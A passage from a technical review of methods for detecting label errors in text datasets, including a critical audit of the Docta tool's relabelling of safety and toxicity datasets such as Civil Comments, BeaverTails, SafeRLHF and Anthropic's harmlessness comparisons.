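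$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i b_i^2}}.$$

In the lock example, suppose the two topic numbers get a weight of 0.1 and the stance number keeps a weight of 1. The similarity between the two lock items then falls from 0.8 to −0.05 and the similarity between the two refusals rises from 0.1 to 0.53, so the nearest neighbour now has the right label.

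In a real embedding, no single number stands for topic or stance, so the method first converts the embedding into uncorrelated numbers with equal variance. It then weights each new number using its mutual information with the noisy labels, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Finally, it runs HOC with the weighted similarity.

For two classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that one version of the measure ranks the parts of an embedding in the correct order of importance, even when some of the labels used to compute it are wrong. If annotators mislabel a share $e_1$ of one class and $e_2$ of the other, the measured information of every part is multiplied by the same factor, $1-e_1-e_2$. With error rates of 5% and 20%, every part seems 75% as informative as it is, so their order is unchanged. The proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. If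 annotators instead tend to mark harmless texts about immigration as unsafe, the parts of the embedding that encode immigration will look informative about harm, and the method will give them more weight.

The table shows errors in percentage points at the lowest of three planted error rates. All the embeddings came from BERT, a 2018 model, so these results apply to an early generation of text embeddings.

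| Text collection | Labels | Confident learning | HOC | HOC with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 14 topics | 5.3 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| AG's News | 4 topics | 11.4 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| Jigsaw | toxic or not | 20.2 | 14.3 | 9.8 |
| Yelp | 1 to 5 stars | 38.8 | 40.9 | 37.4 |

Weighting helped in every case, but least on Yelp, where the estimates were worst. Jigsaw, a set of about 160,000 online comments, is the closest to a safety dataset. Its planted error rate was 11%, and HOC's estimate was off by more than 11 percentage points.

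The estimates were most accurate for labels that name a topic and least accurate for star ratings, as one would expect if BERT mainly encodes topic. Zhu and colleagues suggest another cause: some of the original labels were already wrong. If 20% were wrong beforehand and 10% of all labels are then corrupted at random, 26% end up wrong, and a perfect estimate would look 16 points too high. At a planted rate of 40%, 44% end up wrong and the gap is only 4 points. The estimates for Yelp and Jigsaw became more accurate as the planted rate rose, but this pattern fits both explanations, because stray neighbours also distort the estimate most when the labels are good.

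At the highest rate of planted errors, Zhu and colleagues also used the estimated matrix to correct for label errors during training. Replacing HOC's estimate with the more accurate weighted one raised final accuracy from 82.2% to 85.0% on AG's News and from 91.1% to 97.7% on DBpedia.

### Embeddings trained for the task

Another remedy is to train the embedding model on the labels. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, did this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of 1,666 training pairs and trained BERT on them. They then ran BERT on new pairs, found the nearest training pair to each, and flagged that training pair if its label differed from BERT's prediction. This found 73% of the planted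 errors with a precision of 84%.

The neighbours were not always close in meaning. In one version of the model, a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt had neighbours about people in purple and black clothes, most of them labelled as contradictions. After Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on a larger set with many small edits, a sentence ending in "not" had neighbours that also contained "not" and were also mostly contradictions. BERT wrongly predicted "contradiction" in both cases. The training had made the embeddings sensitive to negation, but more to the presence of "not" than to its effect on the meaning.

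### Confident learning

Confident learning, the best-known rival to neighbour methods, uses a classifier's predicted probability for each class instead of distances between items. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) get these probabilities by cross-validation. They split the data into parts and train on all but one, so that the predictions for each item come from a model that has not seen its label.

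The method then sets the threshold for each class to the average probability that the classifier gives that class among the items labeled with it. An item counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it qualifies for several classes, the method chooses the most probable one. When the resulting class differs from the item's label, the method treats the label as a likely error. The method also tabulates items by given label and likely true class to estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes.

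Suppose a classifier gives "safe" an average probability of 90% among texts labelled "safe", and "unsafe" an average of 60% among texts labelled "unsafe". Confident learning uses these averages as thresholds, so it flags a text labelled "safe" that has a 65% probability of being unsafe, but not a text labelled "unsafe" that has a 65% probability of being safe. The thresholds compensate for a classifier that is more confident about one class than another.

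Like HOC, confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The assumption is less plausible for harm labels, because an ambiguous joke is much easier to mislabel than an explicit threat, even if both are unsafe.

### Ranking labels by loss

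Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) proposed a simpler method in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They fine-tune a language model (train it further on the labelled task) and compute its loss on items it did not train on. As with reward models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.1, and one of 2% gives a loss of 3.9. People then check the labels from highest loss to lowest. A second version averages the predictions of three models.

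The table compares the three-model version with confident learning by the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average precision as a checker works down the list, finding more errors. A random order would score about the dataset's error rate. TweetNLP consists of tweets in which annotators tagged each word's part of speech.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Confident learning | Loss ranking |
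|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | natural | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Amazon reviews | natural | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| SNLI | dissenting annotators, 5% of labels | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| TweetNLP | dissenting annotators, 5% of labels | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP | majority of crowdworkers, 20% of labels | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Most of this lead came from the language model, because confident learning had used much weaker classifiers based on vectors for individual words. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the predictions of their own three models, it scored 0.68 on the first TweetNLP set and 0.62 on SNLI, about the same as loss ranking. Among 13 language models, those with a lower loss on the task were better at finding errors. SimiFeat's results on photographs similarly depended on embedding quality.

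Rajani and colleagues had found loss ranking far less effective. A checker using it would have had to read about 65% of the data to find as many errors as their neighbour method did. But they ranked items by the loss during training, when the model could already have memorised the wrong labels. Chong and colleagues avoided this by ranking only items that the model had not trained on.

The scores on the film and product reviews also depend on what counts as an error. Five crowdworkers read each flagged review, and the label counted as wrong unless at least three of them confirmed it. Of the 1,310 IMDB labels that confident learning flagged, 541 were wrong by this test, a precision of 41%. But workers agreed on a different label for only 183 reviews, or 14% of those flagged. One of these had been labelled positive, although its author, who praised the film's production and soundtrack, called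 the content "pretty horrible". In the other 358 cases no label got three votes, and these may include many mixed reviews that have no single correct label.

The results also varied with who judged the flags. An earlier group of workers judged 55% of the same IMDB flags and 73% of a set of Amazon flags to be errors. Some of them had spent unreasonably little time on the texts, so Chong and colleagues repeated the task with stricter quality checks, and the figures fell to 41% and 51%. With the stricter checks, workers judged 69% of the IMDB labels and 66% of the Amazon labels in equally long lists from loss ranking to be errors.

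### Errors that people make

To test detection on realistic errors, Chong and colleagues replaced correct labels with wrong ones that people had given. In one variant, they used a single annotator's labels wherever these differed from the final answer. In the hardest variant, they replaced experts' labels with the majority vote of crowdworkers.

These human errors were harder to detect than random ones. When a program changed labels at random, the wrong labels had much higher losses than the correct ones. Human errors had lower losses that overlapped with those of correct labels, and so did the natural errors in the film reviews. People tend to make mistakes on the same kinds of text, so a model can learn the mistake as if it were a rule.

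In the majority-vote version of TweetNLP, a model trained on the crowd's labels matched the crowd on 89% of the test words but the experts on only 82%. Anyone with only the crowd's labels would have overestimated its accuracy by seven points. Loss ranking scored only 0.48 on this set (a random order would score about 0.20) because the model had learned many of the crowd's errors and gave them a low loss. Neighbour votes have the same weakness. Treating the experts as correct is reasonable for word classes, but less clearly so for harm.

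### A comparison of four methods

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared SimiFeat and confident learning with two other methods, AUM and CINCER, on 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. AUM tracks how strongly a network favours the given label over the alternatives during training. CINCER looks for suspicious labels that an expert could correct. All the errors were synthetic, added at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. SimiFeat was the best of the four methods at finding them, and confident learning was the worst.

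Goswami and colleagues used a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for correct ones in proportion to how common each is. Correct labels are usually the majority, so a method can score well without flagging any errors. Flagging nothing would score 97 at an error rate of 2%, 85 at 10% and 45 at 40%, an average of 76. The last row of the table adds this baseline to the results for random errors.

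| Method | IMDB film reviews | Hate speech in tweets | Share of data removed, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | 78.5 | 77.7 | 6% |
| AUM | 75.6 | 75.3 | 1% |
| CINCER | 73.3 | 75.2 | 13% |
| Confident learning | 58.4 | 58.9 | 57% |
| Flagging nothing | 75.8 | 75.8 | 0% |

On hate speech, SimiFeat scored only two points higher than flagging nothing. It did better on the film reviews at an error rate of 10%, scoring about 91 against a baseline of 85. At an error rate of 40%, it scored about 48, the same as flagging one label in twenty at random. SimiFeat therefore ranked first on text in large part because it flagged few labels.

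Confident learning, by contrast, removed 57% of the training data on average, far more than the share of wrong labels. Goswami and colleagues blame this for its poor results. They concede that the classifiers may not have trained for long enough, but they suspect the method itself. Chong, Hong and Manning's results with stronger language models suggest that the classifier matters a great deal.

Across all datasets, classifiers trained after cleaning with SimiFeat, AUM or CINCER were not significantly better than those trained on the uncleaned data. On the hate-speech tweets, removing the labels SimiFeat flagged raised the classifiers' score from 73.6 to 76.8 when the data contained no planted errors, but lowered it from 68.5 to 63.1 when the planted errors depended on the content of the tweet.

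### Language models as detectors

A large language model can also check labels without training on the dataset. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, gave four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) the same items with four prompts each. They averaged the probabilities the models assigned to each label and flagged an item if the label with the highest average differed from the recorded one. They used the average probability as a measure of confidence.

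The items came from four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with a source. In one item, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text read "She is the nominee in 2016." The recorded label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%. Two of the researchers reviewed every disagreement without seeing either label, and here they chose the models' label.

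Across the four datasets, the models disagreed with 18% to 39% of the labels, and the reviewers found that 6% to 21% of all labels were wrong. Without a confidence threshold, precision ranged from 28% to 62%. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the flagged labels were errors. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the models missed. Deleting or flipping the flagged training labels improved the resulting classifiers by up to 4%.

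These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better on questions with a factual answer. They also avoid the problem of distance, because they recognize a refusal however many words it shares with a set of instructions. But on questions of harm, the models apply their own standard. If all four were 95% sure that the joke about the deaf man at the concert was harmless, they would flag both the "harmful" label that was a misclick and the one that was a sincere judgment.

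## An audit of safety datasets: what the flagged labels turned out to be

Two of SimiFeat's three developers, Zhaowei Zhu and Yang Liu, later looked for natural errors in safety data. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied SimiFeat to eleven datasets suitable for training harmless chatbots and changed the labels it flagged, an average of 6.16% per dataset. They call this fixing label errors, but people checked only a sample of the changes. Two of the four authors, Zhu and Hao Cheng, work for Docta.ai, the company behind Docta, the open-source tool the paper presents.

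The reason to use such a tool is to save money on checking labels. Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online abuse, paid 1.5 cents per judgment for labels on about two million comments. With ten judgments on each of seven questions per comment, the labels cost roughly two million dollars, and having people check them thoroughly could cost as much again.

### Where the labels came from

Docta computes its embeddings with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose model for comparing sentences by meaning. It compares them by ordinary cosine similarity, without the weights that Zhu, Wang and Liu had proposed for text a year earlier. It then estimates error rates with HOC and flags the lowest-scoring labels in each class, as SimiFeat's ranking version does. All eleven datasets have two classes, so a label can only be changed to the other class.

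Seven of the datasets contain the same comments with different labels. The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Most comments had about ten raters, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), and some had more than a hundred. The raters judged whether each comment was toxic, severely toxic, obscene, sexually explicit, threatening, insulting or an attack on someone's identity. The published score for each question is the share of raters who said yes. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven in ten raters call a comment toxic, a model is meant to predict a 70% chance that a given person will find it toxic.

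Zhu and colleagues turned these shares into yes-or-no labels with low thresholds. A comment counted as toxic, or as an identity attack, if at least 30% of raters said so. For the other five questions the threshold was 10%, so a comment could be labeled a threat when only one rater in ten considered it one. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, another version of the data, uses the recommended threshold of 50%, which makes about 8% of the comments toxic. With the 30% threshold, the share is 14%. So even before any cleaning, about two fifths of the "toxic" labels in the audit belonged to comments that most raters did not consider toxic.

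A low threshold gives accidental clicks the same weight as deliberate ones. Suppose each of ten raters clicks "yes" by accident on one harmless comment in a hundred. With a 10% threshold, $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of harmless comments would get the harmful label. A 30% threshold would require three such accidents on one comment, so about 0.01% would be mislabeled. Chance also matters when nobody misclicks. If 20% of all people would call a comment toxic, a panel of ten has a 32% chance of including at least three of them, enough to label the comment toxic at the 30% threshold.

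The other four datasets contain conversations with chatbots. SafeRLHF, from the same Peking University group as BeaverTails, has two responses to each prompt, each with its own safety label. Zhu and colleagues made each response a separate item, so many items have a neighbour that shares their prompt but whose correct label may be different.

The larger release of BeaverTails contains 333,963 safety labels but only 99,734 distinct texts, because an average of 3.34 people labelled each one, as Ji and colleagues report. Copies of a text have identical embeddings, so unless someone removes the duplicates, an item's nearest neighbours will often be the same text with other people's labels. A flagged label may then be one that the text's other annotators outvoted, and the error estimate would mostly measure disagreement among annotators. Ji and colleagues' 82% agreement rate corresponds to an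 error rate of 10% under HOC's simplest formula. Docta's estimated error rates were 15% for safe texts and 11% for unsafe ones.

Anthropic's red-team data consist of about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour, each rated for harmfulness on a five-level scale. Zhu and colleagues counted the bottom two levels as harmless and the other three as harmful. They also split each conversation into single exchanges and gave every exchange the whole conversation's label. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only in its fifth reply, this step labels the four innocent exchanges before it "harmful". Docta may be right to flag those labels, but the errors come from the splitting, not from Anthropic's annotators. The last dataset, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, started as preference pairs, which raise separate problems.

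### A score for a whole dataset

Zhu and colleagues summarise the quality of a dataset's labels in one number, which they call *credibility*:

$$\Psi = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2K}}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\|T(x) - I\|_F.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $T(x)$ is the noise transition matrix for a text $x$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how far $T(x)$ is from the identity matrix $I$, which is the transition matrix of perfect labels. The formula averages over texts because error rates can vary between them, but in practice HOC estimates a single matrix for the whole dataset.

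With two classes, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of each class that annotators mislabel. The formula then simplifies to

$$\Psi = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2}{2}}.$$

For toxicity, HOC estimated that 29.7% of the non-toxic comments were labeled "toxic" and 22.7% of the toxic ones were labeled "non-toxic". These error rates give a credibility score of 73.6%, which is worse than it looks because labels assigned by coin flips would score 50%. A dataset would score zero only if every label were wrong.

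The estimated matrix cannot describe the full set of comments. If 29.7% of non-toxic comments and 77.3% of toxic ones had the label "toxic", then at least 29.7% of all comments would have it, whatever the mix of the two classes, but only 14% do. Stray neighbours are one possible cause, since they inflate HOC's estimates and are common when embeddings mainly reflect topic. The matrix also implies that at least 22.7% of the labels are wrong, but Docta changed only 4.82%. In all eleven datasets, it changed fewer labels than its estimates implied were wrong. Zhu and colleagues interpret the low credibility that remains after cleaning as a sign that Docta changes labels conservatively.

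| Dataset | Labels changed | Credibility before | Credibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.8% | 73.6% | 80.0% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 5.4% | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| Civil Comments: obscenity | 2.2% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 2.4% | 74.3% | 86.4% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 5.7% | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 4.4% | 73.5% | 79.6% |
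| Civil Comments: threat | 4.0% | 73.3% | 86.3% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Anthropic red-team | 12.4% | 81.9% | 87.5% |

The largest share of changes, 15.1%, was in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Without that dataset the average falls from 6.2% to 5.3%.

Cleaning raised every credibility score, but it was almost certain to, because HOC infers error rates from disagreement between neighbours and Docta flips labels that disagree with their neighbours. Flipping a correct label that differs from its neighbours raises the score just as correcting a mistake does.

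### Examples of changed labels

Some of the label changes that Zhu and colleagues print are plainly right. In BeaverTails, a question about hacking Amazon to get free books was answered with a statement that this can't be done legally. Docta changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". Docta also gave a toxic label to a comment telling a professor that he and his comrades had blood on their hands.

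Other printed changes are harder to defend. In SafeRLHF, a user asks how to get the combination to their boss's safe. The chatbot recommends asking the boss and adds that professional safecrackers exist but are usually expensive. Docta changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe". In the red-team data, a user wants jokes that would help them fit in with racist acquaintances, and the chatbot only asks what kind of material the user means. Docta changed that label from "harmless" to "harmful". In both cases the question resembles dangerous requests, but the answer gives little or no dangerous help. We would expect errors on such examples if the embeddings mainly reflect topic.

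The changes also do not appear to follow a single standard. In BeaverTails, Docta relabelled a description of lock-picking tools as unsafe and instructions for siphoning petrol as safe. In SafeRLHF, it changed the label from unsafe to safe for an answer that links vaccine preservatives to autism and then adds that there is no proven evidence of a causal link. An annotator looking for medical misinformation could reasonably keep the original "unsafe" label.

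### The human check

For a more systematic test, Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 Civil Comments at random from those Docta had flagged and 1,000 from the rest, and in-house reviewers re-examined their toxicity labels. The table shows the reviewers' verdicts on the flagged comments.

| Docta's change | Comments | Reviewers agreed with Docta | Reviewers agreed with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
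| Non-toxic to toxic | 903 | 342 (38%) | 561 (62%) |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 97 | 73 (75%) | 24 (25%) |
| All changes | 1,000 | 415 (42%) | 585 (59%) |

The reviewers judged that 41.5% of the labels Docta flagged were wrong, a little below the average of 51% that *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports for labels that confident learning flagged in several standard benchmarks. A tool with this precision can still help people decide which labels to check, but Docta flipped every label it flagged. By the reviewers' standard, it corrected 415 labels and introduced 585 errors for every 1,000 changes, so the cleaned dataset contains more errors than the original.

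The reviewers also found 189 errors among the 1,000 comments that Docta had not flagged, so Docta had flagged 415 of the 604 errors they found in total. Zhu and colleagues report this as a "hit rate" of 68.7%. Flagged comments made up half of the sample but 4.82% of the full dataset, so the hit rate is not Docta's recall on the full dataset. Flagging half of the sample at random would have produced a hit rate of about 50%.

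The recall can be recovered by giving each half of the sample its true weight. This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's figures:

| | Share of all comments | Error rate | Errors as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.82% | 41.5% | 2.00% |
| Not flagged | 95.18% | 18.9% | 17.99% |

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{0.0200}{0.0200 + 0.1799} \approx 10\%.$$

Docta therefore found about a tenth of what the reviewers considered errors. Sampling error could change this figure by a percentage point or two. Flagging the same number of comments at random would have found 4.8% of the errors, so Docta did about twice as well as chance. Using the same weights, the estimated share of wrong labels was 20.0% before cleaning and 20.8% after.

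### Two standards of toxicity

The reviewers and the original raters were probably applying different standards, although if the reviewers were right, about 400,000 of the two million comments have the wrong toxicity label. According to slides from a Data Council talk, Jigsaw asked raters whether comments were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and people draw those lines in different places. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that groups that have historically been harassed online, such as LGBTQ+ people, were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A small in-house team may easily be stricter or more lenient than Jigsaw's raters.

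The thresholds add a second mismatch, which would lead reviewers to report many errors even if every label followed the 30% rule. Under that rule, "toxic" means that at least 30% of raters find a comment toxic, but a single reviewer reports only a personal view. If 40% of people find a comment toxic, "toxic" is the correct label, but a randomly chosen reviewer will reject it 60% of the time. If 20% find it toxic, the correct label is "non-toxic", and one reviewer in five will count that as an error.

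This also offers a defence of Docta, which relabelled 903 comments as toxic. Suppose 38% of people would find each of these comments toxic. All 903 changes would then be correct under the 30% rule, and single reviewers would still reject 62% of them, as they did. The original raters' votes are not strong evidence against this, because a panel of ten would cast fewer than three "toxic" votes on such a comment about 20% of the time. There is no particular reason to think all 903 comments were like this, but the check cannot rule it out. A new panel of ten or more raters for each comment could rule it out.

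It is also unclear what would make one of these labels an error in the strict sense, because no single annotator gave the label, so no one can withdraw it. The closest equivalent is a label that a much larger panel, following the same instructions, would put on the other side of the threshold. Neither the 415 agreements nor the 585 disagreements between Docta and the reviewers show whether a larger panel would do that.

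A second, smaller check gave a far more favourable result. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 items at random from each of three datasets and collected labels from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a person who saw the models' explanations. They treated the person's final label as correct.

| Share of labels that were correct | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 91.0% | 95.3% |
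| BeaverTails | 89.3% | 95.9% |
| SafeRLHF | 91.5% | 96.6% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the larger check. Docta changed only 4.82% of the toxicity labels, so about 94% of its changes would have to be right to raise accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Reviewers in the larger check accepted only 41.5%. The difference may be partly due to chance, because a random sample of 200 comments contains only about ten that Docta changed. The models' explanations may also have swayed the person towards the models' standard. The larger check covered 1,000 changed labels, so it is the better evidence on precision, at least for toxicity. For BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, people judged the labels only in the small check.

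### The claimed saving in labour

Zhu and colleagues also estimate that Docta saves about 90% of the human work of finding toxic comments that raters missed. The first version of their paper listed this estimate among its main findings, and the published version reports it in an appendix.

The estimate compares searching for mislabelled toxic comments with and without Docta. A reader who checks only the comments that Docta would relabel as toxic finds one that the reviewers would call toxic for every 2.6 comments read (903/342). Without Docta, the reader has to search all the comments labelled "non-toxic", which make up 86% of the dataset. The paper assumes that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled "non-toxic", so this reader would find one for every 29 comments read (86/3). Docta would therefore reduce the number of comments read per error found by $1 - 2.6/29$, or 91%.

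Everything depends on the supposed 3%, and the paper's own check contradicts it. Among 1,000 unflagged comments, only about 142 would have had the label "toxic". Even if the reviewers had rejected every one of those, at least 47 of the 189 errors would be toxic comments with the label "non-toxic". Adding the ones that Docta flagged, missed toxic comments make up at least 6% of the dataset. If all 189 errors were of this kind, the figure would be about 20%. Recalculating the saving for these two limits gives the following results:

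| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Comments read per find without Docta | Saving with Docta |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (the paper's assumption) | 29 | 91% |
| 6% (lower limit from the check) | 14 | 81% |
| 20% (upper limit from the check) | 4 | 40% |

Cutting the reading by 40% to 81% would still be useful, but the reduction applies only to Docta's list, which contains between a twelfth and a quarter of the missed toxic comments. Finding the rest would take another method or a full search.

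### Testing on labels that the algorithm chose

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the labels improves classifiers trained on these data. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the original labels and separately on the cleaned ones. The table shows how many points the classifiers gained from training on cleaned labels, measured by F1 for toxicity and by accuracy for the conversations.

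| Dataset | Classifier | Gain when each is tested on its own kind of labels | Gain when both are tested on unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | BERT | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Civil Comments: toxicity | GPT-2 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| BeaverTails | BERT | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| BeaverTails | GPT-2 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| SafeRLHF | BERT | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| SafeRLHF | GPT-2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic red-team | BERT | 2.9 | 0.8 |
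| Anthropic red-team | GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The gains in the third column come from a circular test, because each classifier was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, original or cleaned. Docta changes flagged labels to match those of similar texts, which makes the labels easier to predict and raises accuracy whether or not the changes are right. A tool that relabelled every text as "safe" would produce a classifier with perfect accuracy on those labels and no ability to detect harm.

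The last column tests both classifiers on the items whose original and cleaned labels agree. Zhu and colleagues argue that these labels are more likely to be correct and that using them removes any bias from the cleaning algorithm. This excludes the changed labels, but the algorithm still decides which items remain. Suppose a test set contains ten similar questions about locks. Eight are correctly labelled "safe", and two, which ask about breaking into a neighbour's house, are correctly labelled "unsafe". If Docta flips those two labels, both questions drop out of the test. A classifier that has learned from cleaned data to call every question about locks safe then scores 100% on the remaining eight, the same score as a classifier that would label all ten correctly.

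On the conversation datasets, the gains mostly shrink to a point or less in this test. Much of the apparent benefit came from changing the test labels. For example, BERT trained on the original BeaverTails labels scored 88.4% on the original test set and 91.6% on its unflagged part.

Results for the rarer kinds of toxicity vary widely. When BERT was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, its F1 for severe toxicity rose from 8 with the original labels to 46 with the cleaned ones. At a score of 8, the classifier hardly ever identified a severely toxic comment correctly. F1 for obscenity fell slightly, from 53 to 51 for BERT and from 51.5 to 50.6 for GPT-2, although it rose when Zhu and colleagues tested on unflagged comments.

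### ChatGPT and human reviewers as judges

Two further tests, both on toxicity, bring in outside judges. In one, ChatGPT decided the label of every test comment on which Docta and the original label disagreed. In the other, the test set was the sample of 2,000 comments from the human check, with the in-house reviewers settling the disputed labels. The classifiers trained on cleaned labels won both times:

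| F1 for toxicity | Original training labels | Cleaned training labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, disputes decided by ChatGPT | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-2, disputes decided by ChatGPT | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| BERT, disputes decided by reviewers | 47.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, disputes decided by reviewers | 41.3 | 55.2 |

These tests are better than the others because Docta no longer supplies the answers to the disputed cases. It still determines which labels count as disputed, so an error it missed can stay in the ChatGPT test set as the correct answer. The share of flagged comments is also about ten times as high in the reviewers' sample as in the full dataset, so disputed cases carry far more weight than they would in normal use.

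The gains in the reviewers' test are surprising because the same reviewers rejected most of Docta's changes. The F1 score may explain the gains, since here it gives no credit for correctly labelling a comment non-toxic. A set of labels with more errors can therefore score higher if it marks more comments as toxic. The table gives F1 scores for the labels of the 1,000 flagged comments, 366 of which the reviewers considered toxic. These scores are not in the paper but were calculated from its counts.

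| Labels for the 1,000 flagged comments | Agreement with reviewers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 58.5% | 10.4 |
| Docta's labels | 41.5% | 53.9 |
| "Toxic" for every comment | 36.6% | 53.6 |

The original labels match the reviewers' labels more often than Docta's do, but their F1 is only a fifth as high. Docta's labels do only slightly better than calling every flagged comment toxic. Cleaning raised the share of "toxic" labels in the dataset from 14% to about 18%, so a classifier trained on the cleaned data will probably label comments toxic more often. That alone could explain its higher F1 in the reviewers' test, and perhaps some of the gain in ChatGPT's test.

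## Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons: when the data are pairs

Docta needs a label for each text, but Anthropic's harmlessness data record only which of two responses a crowdworker considered more harmful, not whether either was harmful in itself. For their audit, Zhu and colleagues split each of more than 42,000 pairs into two conversations and labelled the less harmful one "harmless" and the other "harmful". Because the two conversations usually differ only in the last response, the researchers also added each last response as a separate item with its conversation's label.

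HOC then estimated this noise transition matrix:

| True class | Labelled "harmless" | Labelled "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Harmful | 50.2% | 49.8% |

Both rows of the matrix are the same, as they would be if the labels were assigned by coin flip, so the labels carry no information about the classes. Classifiers trained on these labels did no better than guessing. BERT matched 49.7% of the test labels and GPT-2 matched 50.3%.

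### Why the labels look random

Zhu and colleagues attribute the label errors to splitting the pairs. Both responses in a pair can be harmful, but one of them still gets the label "harmless". In one of their examples, a user asks how to drug someone at a bar and the chatbot goes along with it. The conversation was labeled "harmless" only because a worker had considered the alternative worse. Docta changed the label to "harmful", which is clearly right for the conversation on its own. The worker may still have compared the two responses correctly, in which case the splitting created the error.

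Pairs with two harmful responses are common. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose the better response in each of Anthropic's pairs or declare both toxic or harmful. GPT-4 rejected both responses in 903 of the 2,307 pairs (39%) in the harmlessness test set, compared with under 1% in the corresponding helpfulness set.

But pairs of harmful responses cannot produce a 50% error rate by themselves. Suppose 39 of 100 pairs contain two harmful responses, and the other 61 contain one harmful and one harmless response, correctly labelled. Of the 139 harmful responses, 39 (28%) are wrongly labelled "harmless". None of the 61 harmless responses is mislabelled.

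The choice of neighbours probably explains much of the rest, although Zhu and colleagues do not discuss it. The two halves of a split pair share the whole conversation up to the last response, so each half is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour, but their labels always differ. Under HOC's assumptions, neighbours' labels agree at least half the time. If they agree less often, no error rate fits the data, and the closest fit is an error rate of 50%.

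Suppose annotators err 10% of the time, so that ordinary neighbours agree 82% of the time. If the nearest neighbour of 40% of items is their twin, overall agreement falls to 0.6 × 0.82, or about 49%, and the simple two-class estimate reaches its maximum. HOC uses two neighbours, but twins would distort its counts in a similar way.

Anthropic's collection method adds further clashes. According to Bai and colleagues, a conversation typically produced about four comparisons and continued each time from the response the worker had picked, which in the harmlessness task was the more harmful one. A reply that a worker marked as more harmful in the second turn therefore appears in both conversations compared in the third turn, one of which is labeled "harmless".

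The labels are clearly not random when read as comparisons. GPT-4 chose one response in 1,284 of the harmlessness pairs that Liu and colleagues tested, and it agreed with the worker in 799 of them, or 62%. Agreement that far above 50% would almost never occur by chance in so many pairs. Not all of the 485 disagreements are labeling mistakes, because GPT-4 was instructed to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the workers looked only for harm.

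### What cleaning changed

Docta changed 15.1% of the labels, and the dataset's credibility score rose from 50.0% to 76.7%. Zhu and colleagues write that the cleaning made the transition matrix identifiable, meaning that the data determine it, which they did not before cleaning. If both classes receive the two labels equally often, a dataset with 10% harmful texts produces the same label frequencies as one with 90%, so HOC cannot estimate how common harm is.

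Training on cleaned labels raised BERT's accuracy from 48.0% to 63.2% and GPT-2's from 52.2% to 61.5% on test items whose labels Docta left unchanged. These are the largest gains in the audit's conversation data, but Docta also determined which items remained in the test, as it did for the other datasets.

Cleaning the halves of a pair separately can also erase or reverse the worker's preference. If Docta changes one label, both responses have the same label, and the pair no longer shows which was worse. If it changes both, it reverses the preference. The cleaned labels may help to train a harm classifier, but training a reward model requires knowing which response the worker preferred.

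### Turning a pair into one vector

The alternative is to keep each pair together and label it by whether the first or the second response won. A neighbour method then needs one vector per pair.

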